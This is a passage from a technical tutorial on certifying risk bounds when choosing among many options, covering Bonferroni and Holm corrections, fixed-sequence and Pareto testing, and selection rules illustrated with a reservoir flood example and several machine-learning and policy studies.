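A 95% upper bound is too low at most 5% of the time for an option that the operator named before seeing the data, but it can be too low far more often for an option picked because of the data. Suppose all 20 release rules have a true failure rate of 1.5% in some season, and each has its own 200 runs. The exact binomial bound is then too low only for a rule with no failures, whose bound is 1.49%. Any one rule has no failures in 4.9% of repetitions, within the 5% that δ allows. But in 63% of repetitions at least one of the 20 has no failures, and an operator who picks the lowest bound picks such a rule, so the bound on the chosen rule is too low 63% of the time.

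More runs would make the shortfall smaller, but it would occur almost as often. Each bound would still fail in up to 5% of repetitions, and the operator would still tend to choose options whose bounds had failed.

### Dividing δ among the options

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the operator calculates each of the K bounds with failure probability δ/K,

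$$P(U_k<R_k\text{ for some }k)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(U_k<R_k)\;\le\;K\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}=\delta.$$

With the union correction, also called the Bonferroni correction, all K bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, including the bound on the chosen option, however it was chosen. The correction needs no assumption about how the options' results depend on each other, so the operator can run all twenty rules on the same 200 storms, provided the storms are independent.

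Making the bounds hold for all K options at once raises each one by an amount that grows with the logarithm of K. After n runs without a failure, the bound is about ln(K/δ)/n. With δ = 5%, that is 3.0/n for one option, 6.0/n for 20, 7.6/n for 100 and 9.2/n for 500. Going from one option to 20 therefore doubles the bound, and going from 20 to 500 raises it by only about half. Hoeffding's bound has the logarithm under a square root, so going from one option to 20 widens its margin by only 41%.

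An operator who can add runs needs relatively few more to make up for this, but with a fixed sample, an acceptable rule can become much less likely to pass. Tested alone with 2,000 runs, the earlier rule with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 79% chance of passing a 1% limit. As one of twenty rules, it may be allowed only 8 failures instead of 12, which lowers its chance of passing to about 33%.

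The correction is also stricter than necessary when options tend to do well or badly together. If all twenty rules always gave identical results, their bounds would fail together, and the chance of any failure would be δ/20 instead of δ.

### Holm's step-down

If the operator has a risk limit and only needs a list of the rules that meet it, a method based on p-values can produce a longer list at the same δ. A rule's p-value is the probability that a rule with a failure rate exactly at the limit would fail no more often than this one did. The exact binomial bound is at or below the limit precisely when the p-value is at most δ, so checking the bound and checking the p-value give the same answer.

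Holm's 1979 procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The operator compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The operator certifies that all the rules before that point meet the limit.

The later, easier thresholds still keep the probability of certifying any unsafe rule to at most δ. Suppose m of the K rules are unsafe, and consider the first unsafe rule that the operator certifies. The operator has certified at most K − m rules before it, all of them safe, so the threshold at that step is at most δ/m. An error therefore requires at least one of the m unsafe rules to have a p-value of at most δ/m. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most m · δ/m = δ.

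*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a preprint on choosing among language-model configurations, gives an example with 24 options and δ = 5%. Nine options pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/24 = 0.00208. The tenth has a p-value of 0.00289, which is above Bonferroni's threshold but below Holm's threshold for the tenth step, 0.05/15 = 0.00333. The tenth option was the best of those certified, so using Holm's step-down procedure instead of Bonferroni changed the choice.

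Holm's list always includes everything on Bonferroni's list. But the first threshold is the same in both, so if no option passes Bonferroni's test, none passes Holm's. Holm's procedure helps an operator who already has some certified options and wants a better one. Unlike the union correction, it doesn't give a valid numerical bound for every option.

### Testing in a fixed order

An operator who knows roughly which rules are safest can avoid the correction. They fix an order for the rules before seeing the data, test each in turn at the full δ, and stop at the first that doesn't pass. The rules before it are certified. This is fixed-sequence testing, one of the procedures that *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses to choose settings for trained machine-learning models.

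It may seem that twenty tests at 5% each must add up to more than 5%. They don't, because only one of them can cause the first error. Let $j^*$ be the first rule in the order whose true risk exceeds the limit $c$. The true risks and the order determine which rule this is, and the data have no influence on it. Since testing stops at the first rule that doesn't pass, the operator can't certify any unsafe rule without certifying $j^*$ as well. Hence

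$$P(\text{the operator certifies an unsafe rule})\;\le\;P(U_{j^*}\le c<R_{j^*})\;\le\;\delta.$$

The number of unsafe rules after $j^*$ makes no difference. The order doesn't have to be good either, because a bad order only makes the operator stop early.

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) gives this proof for a language model that can answer a question with or without a long chain of reasoning. The system skips the reasoning if an uncertainty score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold can only add errors, so the natural order is to test thresholds from the lowest up. If the lowest one fails, the system always reasons. In one experiment on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a tolerated loss of 0.08, the average loss was 0.06 and the system saved more than 40% of the tokens. The proof needs the bound for each threshold to be valid on its own. The paper's default bound relies on a normal approximation,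 so the guarantee is also approximate with small samples.

Whether a fixed order beats Bonferroni depends on how far down the order the useful rules are. Suppose again that each rule has a true failure rate of 0.5%, a limit of 1% and its own 2,000 runs. The first rule passes 79% of the time, but each later rule can pass only if all the earlier ones do. The chance of passing falls to 39% for the fourth rule and 31% for the fifth, which is already below Bonferroni's 33%. This example is unfavorable to a fixed order because all the rules are equally risky. If the early rules are much safer than the limit requires, they pass almost every time and rarely block the later ones. For release rules, an order from the emptiest reservoir to the fullest would probably achieve this.

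With plenty of data, the choice of procedure may hardly matter. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose among 1,001 possible thresholds for labelling objects in photographs, using 4,000 photographs for the tests and a limit of 50% on the average share of wrong labels. The median photograph got six labels under fixed-sequence testing and five under Bonferroni. At the 75th and 90th percentiles, the two procedures gave the same number of labels.

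Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme, in which each option starts with a share of δ. Once the analyst certifies an option, its share moves to other options by rules set in advance. Fixed-sequence testing gives the first option all of δ, while Holm's procedure starts with equal shares. In all these schemes, the chance of any false certification is at most δ. The analyst can therefore use the same data to pick any certified option, such as the one with the highest utility.

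### Learning the order from separate data

Many sets of options have no obvious order. The operator can then split the runs in two, using the first part to pick one option and the second to test it. The option is fixed before the second part is examined, so one test at the full δ is enough. But only that option is tested, so if it doesn't pass, the operator has no other option to choose.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, nominate a sequence of options instead. They use the first part of the data to find the Pareto frontier, the options for which no other option looks better on every objective. They sort the frontier by estimated p-value, starting with the most clearly safe option, and run a fixed-sequence test on the second part of the data. The proof above still applies because they fix the order before looking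 at the second part.

The sequence is useful because it drops the options off the frontier. Each option tested adds a point where testing could stop, so testing one that is both riskier and less useful than its neighbour is a waste. Along the frontier, each step towards more risk brings some gain in utility.

They applied the method to a 12-layer language model that can run faster by skipping layers, attention heads or parts of the text. Three thresholds control the skipping, with 18 × 20 × 18 = 6,480 combinations. They limited the loss of accuracy, with δ = 10%, and minimised computation. A Bonferroni correction would leave each combination a δ of about 0.0015%. On five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other valid procedures they tried, including one that sorted all the combinations by p-value without first reducing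 them to a frontier. When they tested each combination at 10% with no correction, the chosen setting broke the accuracy limit in more than 10% of the data splits on the one task for which they report this comparison.

Splitting the data leaves fewer runs for the test. If the operator uses 1,000 of each rule's 2,000 runs to find the order, a rule can fail at most 4 of the other 1,000 and still pass. A rule with a true failure rate of 0.5% then passes 44% of the time if it comes first. That is better than Bonferroni on all 2,000 runs (33%) but much worse than an order known beforehand (79%). If the operator has real knowledge about the options, it makes sense to use that before using runs to find the order.

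### When an option must pass in every condition

A single rule used in all five seasons must meet the limit in each one. Correcting for the 20 rules is enough, even though there are 100 cells.

An unsafe rule exceeds the limit in at least one season, and it passes that season's test with probability at most δ. Certification requires passing in every season, so the other four tests can only lower the rule's chance of being certified. The operator can therefore test each season at the full level available to the rule. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test and usually cite Berger (1982). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same result for several kinds of risk at once, showing that the largest of an option's p-values is itself a valid p-value. Equivalently, the highest of a rule's five seasonal bounds is a valid upper bound on its risk in its worst season.

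The result covers only the statement about the worst season. An operator who also wants to publish all five seasonal bounds and have them all hold at once needs to correct for the seasons too.

Requiring an option to pass under every condition reduces power, the chance that a safe option passes. An option that passes each of 20 independent conditions with probability 0.95 passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the reservoir example, with 2,000 runs per cell and a correction for twenty rules, a rule with half the permitted failure rate passes a given season 33% of the time and all five seasons only 0.4% of the time. It would need roughly 8,000 runs per cell to have a 95% chance of passing all five.

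This assumes that the rule is equally close to the limit in all seasons. A season in which the rule almost never fails needs few runs, so most of the runs should go to the seasons in which it is near the limit. The operator can identify these with a pilot sample and keep that sample out of the final bounds. Dropping a rule after one clearly bad season is harmless, since a dropped rule can't be falsely certified.

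Pooling the seasons and testing the average would give a much weaker guarantee, though it would be easier. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a limit on the overall risk does not control how the errors are spread, so all of them could fall in a single group.

### A separate choice in each condition

If the operator may switch rules with the season, they must make five choices and report five bounds. The stricter of two possible guarantees is that all five bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. This requires a union correction over all 100 cells, with δ/100 for each.

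The weaker guarantee limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported bounds that fail. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced this rate in 2005. Their procedure lets the analyst select S of N quantities and calculate each selected bound with failure probability δS/N. In the reservoir example, S is 5 and N is 100, so each bound gets δ/20. Their general proof requires independent estimates or a particular kind of positive dependence. The example needs neither, because the analyst makes one choice per season and δ/20 is also the union correction within a season. Each season's reported bound therefore fails with probability at most δ, so the expected share of failures among the five is also at most δ.

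The table shows what each promise costs when δ is 5% and the limit is 1%.

| What the operator needs | δ for each bound | Runs without a failure, per cell |
|---|---|---|
| One rule named in advance, in one season | 5% | 299 |
| One of 20 rules, in one season | 0.25% | 597 |
| One of 20 rules, passing in all five seasons | 0.25% | 597 |
| A rule for each season, at most 5% of reported bounds wrong on average | 0.25% | 597 |
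| A rule for each season, at most a 5% chance of any wrong bound | 0.05% | 757 |

With the weaker guarantee, the chance that at least one of the five bounds is wrong can be as high as 25%. That may be acceptable if the consequences average out over many seasons, but not if one bad season could destroy the dam. The strict guarantee seems worth using when it requires only 160 more runs.

Limiting the share of errors is dangerous if the analyst certifies many options and then uses only one. Even if only one of 20 certificates is false, an error share of 5%, that certificate probably belongs to an option whose results were unusually lucky, so that option is also the most likely to look best. Shihab and colleagues reject this kind of control for their own problem for this reason. If the analyst counts only the chosen option, S is 1, Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure gives δ/K, and the two guarantees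 are the same.

### StepCOPS, a floor proposed on one sample and certified on another

Holm's procedure tests whether an option meets a given limit. Finding the option with the best guaranteed tail requires a bound for each option, and testing many candidate bounds per option would require a further correction. StepCOPS avoids this correction by using one sample to propose a single bound for each option and a second, independent sample to test it.

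Its options are 24 language-model configurations, made from six small open models, two system prompts and two settings for the randomness of the output. The test prompts come from 11 benchmarks in five equally weighted domains (safety, toxicity, truthfulness, appropriate refusal and factual accuracy). Three other language models rate every answer from 0 to 100, and the answer's score is the median rating minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. High scores are good, so the aim is a lower bound on the 10% quantile, which is equivalent to an upper bound on VaR with β = 10% when the loss is the negative of the score.

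The procedure has four steps:

1. On 4,000 prompts, take each configuration's 7.5th percentile as its proposed floor.
2. On 2,500 fresh prompts, count how many of its scores fall below that floor. The p-value is the probability of a count this low or lower if 10% of all its scores were below the floor.
3. Apply Holm's step-down to the 24 p-values with δ = 5%.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest certified floor, or abstain if none reaches a minimum set in advance.

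The proposals can be arbitrarily crude because validity depends only on the second sample. All 24 configurations can answer the same prompts. The preprint also has a variant that maximises the average score among configurations with a high enough floor.

Shihab and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times and judged the floors against a separate sample of 30,000 prompts. They compared the procedure with the same proposals under Bonferroni, and with an exact simultaneous method that uses one sample to calculate a bound at δ/24 for every configuration.

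| Method | Chosen configuration's floor was valid | Average certified floor | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simultaneous | 96.0% | 60.9 | 0% |
| Proposals with Bonferroni | 97.0% | 60.9 | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS | 96.4% | 62.4 | 2.4% |

On these figures, StepCOPS certifies a floor 1.5 points higher than either alternative. Raising the proposal level from the 7.5th percentile to the 9th increased the average floor to 63.0, but abstentions rose to 12.6%.

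Two of the results are hard to reconcile with the procedure as described. The first is the reported coverage, which implies that 18 of the 500 chosen floors were invalid. A proposed floor is invalid only if fewer than 300 of the 4,000 proposal scores lie at or below the true 10% quantile, where the expected number is 400. With independent prompts, the probability of this is below one in ten million, so practically every proposal should be valid before certification starts. The second is the comparison with the exact method. Given the same 2,500 prompts, that method would use each configuration's 208th lowest score, the 8.3rd percentile, which should usually give a higher floor than the 7.5th percentile, not a lower one. Dependent prompts or an undescribed difference in the set-up might explain these figures. The proof that the floors are valid and the argument that Holm certifies at least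 as much as Bonferroni are both sound, but the gain of 1.5 points needs independent replication.

The sample sizes for the exact method follow from binomial arithmetic and don't depend on the experiment. With few runs, the only valid lower bound lies far out in the tail. With 50 runs and 20 options there is no valid bound, because a sample of 50 contains none of the worst 10% of outcomes about 0.5% of the time, twice the 0.25% error rate each option is allowed. Shihab and colleagues calculate that keeping the bound on the 10th percentile at or above the sample's 5th percentile takes 248 runs for 20 options, 344 for 100 and 427 for 500, so 25 times as many options require only 1.7 times as many runs.

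These numbers count independent runs. In a second study, on simulated robots, Shihab and colleagues cut long sequences of movement into chunks and treated the chunks as separate runs. The exact method's bounds for 20 options should all have held in 95% of repetitions. They all held in 95.7% of repetitions when the sequences were independent, but in only 83.9% when the chunks were strongly correlated.

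The certified floor applies to the judges' score, and Shihab and colleagues state that it isn't a guarantee about human preferences or actual harm. In their checks, rewording a refusal while keeping its meaning moved the combined score by more than 20 points in 8.9% of cases. That rate is high when the target is the worst 10% of answers, and more prompts would not reduce it. The floor also covers only the equal mix of five domains, not each domain individually. Certifying each domain would require the separate tests described above, with a sample for every domain.

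## Choosing an option once the bounds are known

Even with a valid bound on every option's risk, the operator still has to weigh risk against utility. Four common ways of doing this are:

- **Lowest bound:** take the option with the lowest upper bound on risk.
- **Bounded constraint:** take the option with the highest utility among those whose bound is within the risk limit.
- **Weighted rule:** take the option with the highest utility minus a weight times the bound.
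- **Baseline rule:** keep a known option unless the data show that another one is better.

If the bounds hold for all options at once, the operator can choose between these rules after seeing the bounds. But the rules can select very different options.

### One example, several answers

Suppose the operator compares four options, A to D, for one season (unrelated to the earlier rules A and B). The limit on the probability of a severe flood is 2%. Utility is the income from power as a share of the maximum, and we treat it as known exactly. Option C keeps the reservoir nearly empty.

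| Option | Severe floods | Utility | Estimated risk | 95% exact bound | Corrected for 4 options | Corrected for 24 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 1.96% | 2.28% |
| B | 1 in 200 | 0.85 | 0.5% | 2.35% | 3.15% | 4.13% |
| C | 0 in 1,000 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.44% | 0.62% |
| D | 36 in 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 2.37% | 2.59% | 2.83% |

Plug-in selection takes D, because all four estimates are below 2% and D has the highest utility.

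C has the lowest bound, so choosing it gives the strongest safety guarantee that the data allow. However, its utility is 0.50 lower than that of A, whose bound is also within the limit. Minimising the bound makes more sense when the options are about equally useful.

The bounded constraint excludes B and D and selects A. B fails because it has so few runs; one flood in 236 runs would have passed. D has many runs, but its estimated risk is so close to the limit that it would need about 13,500 runs at the same failure rate to pass. If all four estimates were exactly right, D would satisfy the limit and choosing A would give a regret of 0.10. But an option with a true risk of 2.2% would have 36 or fewer floods in the same number of runs about one time in eight, so D could easily be over the limit.

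The weighted rule's choice depends on the weight:

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.615 | 0.270 | 0.663 | D |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.380 | 0.240 | 0.426 | A |
| 40 | 0.124 | −0.090 | 0.180 | −0.048 | C |

The choice switches at weights of about 14.7 and 35.9. A weight of 10 means that the operator would give up 0.10 of utility to lower the bound by one percentage point. If a severe flood costs ten times the maximum income for the season, then utility minus ten times the true risk is the expected net benefit. The weighted rule uses the upper bound in place of the true risk. If it used the estimates instead, B would score highest at all three weights.

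A weight doesn't enforce a limit. At a weight of 10, the operator selects D even though its bound is above 2%. A constraint can also select options that no weight would. If the limit were 2.36%, the bounded constraint would select B. No weight selects B, because its bound is only slightly lower than D's. B beats D only at weights above 200, where C is far ahead of both.

For the baseline rule, suppose C is already in use. If "better" means more useful and within the limit, A replaces C. If the new option must also be at least as safe as C, no option can replace C. C had no floods, so its true risk may be zero, and no finite sample can show that another option's risk is zero.

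Comparing an option's bound with the baseline's doesn't show that the option is safer. To show that, the operator needs a bound on the difference between their risks. For example, A has a lower bound than B only because B has fewer runs, even though B's estimated risk is half of A's. Shihab and colleagues prove only that, if their certified floors hold, the true tail of the option with the best floor is at least as good as the baseline's floor. It may still be worse than the baseline's true tail.

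### What the length of the list does to the choice

Each 95% bound above is valid for an option named in advance. The union correction for four options raises A's bound to 1.96%, which is just within the limit. Adding a fifth option would raise it above the limit and exclude A.

Suppose the operator had tested 24 options on the same data and then narrowed them down to these four. The correction has to count all 24, so A's bound is 2.28% and only C passes. The utility of the selected option falls from 0.80 to 0.30, although nothing about A has changed and the other 20 options may have had no realistic chance of passing. Under Holm's procedure, A would pass only if at least 20 of the other 23 options had passed first. If the operator had fixed the testing order beforehand, with C first and A second, A would still be tested at the full 5% level.

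The weighted rule is much less sensitive to the longer list. At a weight of 20, it still selects A when the bounds are corrected for 24 options. A scores 0.34, against 0.33 for D and 0.18 for C. A hard limit can turn a small increase in a bound into a large loss of utility. This is a reason to prefer a weight when the limit is a rough guess, but not when a licence or a regulator sets it.

### Setting a floor before maximising the average

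Shihab and colleagues compared two of these approaches on seven simulated robot control tasks, each with 20 trained controllers as options. Higher returns are better, so the cautious bound is a lower bound on the 10% quantile of the return. One selector chose the controller with the highest bound. The other chose the controller with the highest estimated mean among those whose bound reached a floor, set at the guaranteed tail of the policy that had generated the data.

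| Selection | Mean return | 10% quantile of return | Runs below the failure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated mean | 3,997 | 2,490 | 13.5% |
| Highest bound on the tail | 3,638 | 3,293 | 3.5% |
| Highest mean above the floor | 3,891 | 3,186 | 4.2% |

Choosing the controller with the highest bound lowered mean return by 359 points and gained 803 points in the tail. The constrained selector recovered 253 of the 359 points (70.5%) and kept 696 of the 803 (86.7%). It used the exact simultaneous bounds, not the floors that StepCOPS proposes and then certifies. Those bounds already held for all 20 controllers at once, so the selector needed no extra correction.

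This is encouraging for the bounded constraint, but the evidence is weak. The preprint gives no paired confidence intervals. Its averages also mix tasks with very different scales, so the two percentages mostly reflect the tasks with large returns. Two of the seven datasets came from a collection process that changed over time, which violates the sampling assumption behind the bounds. In every task, at least one controller reached the floor, so the study doesn't show how much performance is lost when the constrained selector has to abstain.

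### Letting a confidence level set the penalty

In the reservoir example, utility was known and only the risk was uncertain. In many decisions the benefit itself is uncertain. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, which they revised in January 2026, choose a policy π by maximising

$$\hat V(\pi)-k\,\hat s(\pi),$$

where $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimated average welfare under the policy and $\hat s(\pi)$ is the standard error of that estimate. They call the standard error "estimation risk", which is different from tail risk. A programme that ruins a few people and helps everyone else could have a small standard error if the study behind it was large, and the penalty would then hardly affect it.

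With k = 0, this is plug-in selection. As k increases, the choice moves along a frontier of policies, each with the highest estimated welfare for its level of estimation risk. The paper shows that a risk-averse decision maker with normally distributed beliefs about welfare will choose a point on this frontier for some k, which depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk.

The paper's own proposal sets k by a confidence level. For each policy, take the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true welfare and divide it by the standard error. Then take the largest of these errors over all policies, and let k be the value that this maximum stays below with 95% probability. The analyst finds k by simulating normal errors with the same correlations as the estimates. Whenever the largest error is below k,

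$$V(\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi)-k\,\hat s(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The quantity the analyst maximised is therefore also a lower bound on the chosen policy's true welfare. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this a reporting guarantee, because the analyst can report the bound without correcting it further for having chosen the policy with the highest bound. When the policies' estimates tend to err together, k can be smaller than the union correction would require, because it accounts for correlations.

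The guarantee is approximate because it depends on the estimates being close to normally distributed. That assumption becomes more accurate as samples grow, but it would be poor for a failure rate based on one or two failures. The exact binomial bound doesn't need it.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to 14 social programmes in the United States, using estimates from randomised trials. They measure welfare by the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. They group the programmes by the age of the recipients and let the decision maker divide a budget within each group.

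| Recipients | Rule | Allocation | Estimated benefit per dollar | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Plug-in | All to a wrap-around employment service | 1.39 | −2.06 |
| Over 25 | With penalty | 97% Medicaid for single adults, 3% adult job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Plug-in | All to Head Start (preschool) | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| 25 and under | With penalty | 52% Head Start, 48% a Wisconsin college grant | 1.64 | 0.78 |

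The employment service had the highest estimate among the adult programmes, but its standard error was 1.11. Medicaid's estimate was 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04. The penalised choice is Medicaid, which has 0.22 less estimated benefit per dollar but lets the decision maker claim with about 95% confidence that each dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit.

The figures in the table imply that k is about 3.1 for the adult programmes, compared with 1.645 for a single policy named in advance. But the move to Medicaid doesn't depend on such a strict penalty. If the whole budget had to go to one programme, Medicaid would beat adult job training, its closest competitor, for any k above about 0.6.

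For the younger group, the case for caution is less clear. The two programmes in the penalised allocation have similar standard errors (0.47 and 0.38), so the improvement comes mainly from splitting the budget. The errors in the two estimates partly cancel if they are independent, which the paper assumes for all 14 programmes. The paper also infers the standard errors from published confidence intervals and accepts each original study's modelling choices. Other forecasts of later earnings, for example, give larger values for early childhood programmes. The lower bound covers only sampling error, but for Head Start the modelling choices may matter as much.

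The paper also simulates four decisions based on field experiments, using the original estimates as the true values. The penalty lowered average regret, measured here against the best achievable welfare, in two of the four and raised it in the others. It did worst in a choice among 625 ways of assigning savings schemes to people in Kenya, where it raised average regret from 16% to 28%. That simulation probably makes the penalty look worse than it is. The policy with the highest estimate also had the largest standard error, so its lead was probably partly luck, but the simulation counts all of it as real.

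### When no option passes

If option C were not on the list of 24, no option would pass and the operator would have to abstain. Abstaining is itself a result, but it does not mean that the options are unsafe.

For an option with 2,000 runs and a limit of 2%, 29 floods or fewer are enough to show with 95% confidence that the risk is within the limit. About 52 or more are needed to show, at the same confidence, that the risk is above it. A count in between shows neither, so the operator can't certify D, which had 36 floods, but can't show that its risk is above the limit either. More testing is often useful in such a case, whereas an option with 60 floods needs replacing or redesigning.

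Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a preprint from the company Scale AI, build abstention into a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use. The agent works with human reviewers. It completes each case and states its confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold go to a person. If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the reliability of the whole system is

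$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,h.$$

The evaluator uses one set of cases to find the cheapest threshold that seems to meet a reliability target, then tests that threshold, unchanged, on a separate set. The system qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on R reaches the target. Otherwise the verdict is "not qualified" or "insufficient evidence". Any change to the threshold requires a new test set.

This prohibition matters in the reservoir example too. Option B was only 36 flood-free runs short of passing, so the operator might add runs until the bound drops below 2%. But checking after every run and stopping as soon as B passes gives it many chances to pass by luck, and the ordinary exact bound doesn't account for this. A fresh sample of a size fixed in advance avoids the problem. With 236 new runs, B passes if it has at most one flood, which happens about 67% of the time if its true risk is 0.5%.

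In READY's case study, 16 agent systems answered audit questions about patient records, with 750 cases in total. Two systems had nearly the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the slightly more accurate system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%. The second system's stated confidence was evidently more useful for finding its mistakes.

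If nobody has measured the reviewers' accuracy, h, the evaluator has to assume a value for it, and the guarantee holds only under that assumption. The procedure therefore also reports the lowest h at which the system would still qualify. For example, if an agent decides 70% of cases itself and gets 80% of them right, reviewers must get at least two thirds of the rest right for the system to reach 76% accuracy, even before allowing for sampling error.

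The other condition is that each claim covers one system and one target, both fixed in advance. Chatrath and colleagues state that claims about several systems or targets at once need a simultaneous method. A buyer who tests 16 systems and picks one that qualifies therefore needs the corrections for multiple options.

### How often an approval is wrong

A procedure that often abstains can keep its guarantee even if most of the options it approves are unsafe. This is because the guarantee limits unsafe approvals as a share of all runs, including those where the procedure abstains, rather than as a share of approvals.

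Suppose an agency tests 1,000 candidates one at a time at δ = 5%. Of these, 900 are just over the risk limit, and 5% of them pass, which gives 45 false approvals. The other 100 are safe but hard to certify, and a third of them pass, which gives 33 correct approvals. More than half of the approved candidates are then unsafe, even though each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate. This is close to a worst case, since candidates far over the limit would almost never pass. More runs per candidate help because more of the safe candidates then pass.

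Abstention also depends on sample size. Shihab and colleagues varied the number of prompts in the certification step for their 24 language-model configurations. Their procedure abstained in 18.4% of repetitions with 500 prompts, 8.6% with 1,000, 2.4% with 2,500 and 1.0% with 5,000. The configurations were the same throughout, so the frequent abstentions with 500 prompts were due to a lack of data.

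### Falling back on a baseline

Some decisions have to end with a chosen option, because something has to run in the meantime. The preprint *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline rule for such a case. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and a scoring model selects the highest-scoring one. The options are the possible values of N, and the baseline is N = 1, which uses the model's first answer.

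A larger N is not always better, because with more answers to choose from, the winner is increasingly likely to be one that the scoring model overrates. The preprint illustrates this with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, the score of the selected answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

To choose N, the analyst has a log of prompts, each with one answer and a measured reward such as whether the answer was correct. The method estimates how best-of-N would have done by reweighting this log. An answer that scores higher than a share F of fresh answers to the same prompt gets a weight of about

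$$N\,F^{\,N-1},$$

assuming that no two answers have the same score and that each individual answer is rare. With N = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile counts about 7.4 times and a median answer counts for almost nothing. On average over prompts, the weights reduce the effective size of the log to about an eighth. With N = 64 it is about a thirty-second, so the estimates for large N are noisy and a plug-in choice could easily favour one of them by luck. The full estimator also uses a model of the reward, which can reduce the noise.

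The analyst then calculates simultaneous lower confidence bounds on the improvement over N = 1 for every candidate N. The rule selects the N with the largest bound, or keeps N = 1 if none of the bounds is positive. Because each bound applies to the difference from the baseline, the rule avoids the mistake of comparing two separate bounds.

Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the selected N does no worse than the baseline, provided the log is large enough for the normal approximation to hold. They also prove that with enough data the rule reaches the best average reward among the candidates. But with a small log, the rule may keep N = 1 even when a larger N would be better.

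Unlike READY, which compares a system with a fixed target and may reject every system, the best-of-N rule always returns something to use. However, it guarantees only that the average reward will not fall below the baseline's, so rare severe errors could become more common while the average improves. If the model's first answers already produce severe errors too often, falling back on N = 1 does not fix that.

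## When choosing by the bound beats choosing by the estimate

Choosing by an upper bound can only beat choosing by the estimate if it selects a different option, and often it doesn't. Suppose every option's bound is its estimate plus the same margin w, so that $U_k=\hat R_k+w$. Then for any options j and k and any risk limit c,

$$U_j\le U_k\iff \hat R_j\le \hat R_k,\qquad\qquad U_k\le c\iff \hat R_k\le c-w.$$

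If every bound exceeds its estimate by the same amount w, the option with the lowest bound also has the lowest estimate, and a limit of c on the bounds allows the same options as a limit of c − w on the estimates.

The margin of an exact binomial bound varies with the number of failures, but with equal samples the result is much the same. For a fixed number of runs and a fixed δ, the bound rises with every additional failure, so the release rule with the fewest failures has the lowest bound, and a limit on the bound is equivalent to a maximum number of failures. The bound then only determines how much stricter the limit on the estimates has to be. With 2,000 runs per rule, a 1% limit on the bound is the same as a 0.6% limit on the estimate, or 0.4% after correcting for 20 rules.

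For CVaR, whether the bound and the estimate can rank options differently depends on the bound. The simple margin depends only on the number of runs, β and δ, so it doesn't change the ranking when all options have the same number of runs. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound can change it. With 1,000 runs and β and δ both at 5%, this bound ranks options by their 11 or so largest losses, while the estimate uses the 50 largest. Suppose one option's 50 largest losses are all 0.2, while another's are 11 losses of 0.5 and 39 of 0.1. The estimated CVaRs are 0.20 and 0.19, so choosing by the estimate picks the second option. The upper bounds are 0.82 and 0.89, so choosing by the bound picks the first.

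Otherwise, the ranking changes only when the estimates differ in precision, usually because some options have far more data than others.

### Pessimism, neutrality and optimism with unequal data

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse this case for mean rewards. A decision maker has $n_k$ observations of option k, can't collect more, and wants the option with the highest mean reward. There is no risk limit, and regret is the gap in mean reward between the best option and the chosen one. They study every rule that picks the option with the highest value of

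$$\hat\mu_k+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the option's average observed reward. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, which chooses by a lower confidence bound on reward. Zero gives plug-in selection and a positive α gives an optimistic rule. If the loss is minus the reward, the pessimistic rule is the one that picks the lowest upper bound on the mean loss.

For given sample sizes, a rule's worst case is its largest regret over all the problems it might face. No rule can make this smaller than a constant divided by the square root of the smallest sample size. Their most surprising result is that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of this limit (they are minimax optimal up to logarithms), as long as α is no larger than an ordinary confidence margin would require. This happens because each rule's worst case involves the option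 with the least data. A pessimistic rule may reject that option when it is the best, and an optimistic rule may choose it when it is bad, because there is too little data to tell which is true.

The theorem describes how regret shrinks as samples grow, but it is little help with small samples. With 20 options, its upper limit on regret exceeds the range of possible means until the least-tested option has about 540 observations.

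Xiao and colleagues then derive separate regret bounds for the three rules. To state these bounds in terms of risk, let options 1 to K run from safest to riskiest, let $\Delta_i$ be how much riskier option i is than option 1, and let $w_i=\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)/n_i}$ be option i's confidence margin.

| Rule | Average extra risk is at most δ plus the smallest value, over i, of | What makes this small |
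|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\Delta_i+2w_i$ | one good option with plenty of data |
| Plug-in | $\Delta_i+w_i+\max_{j>i}w_j$ | a good option with plenty of data, and plenty on every worse option |
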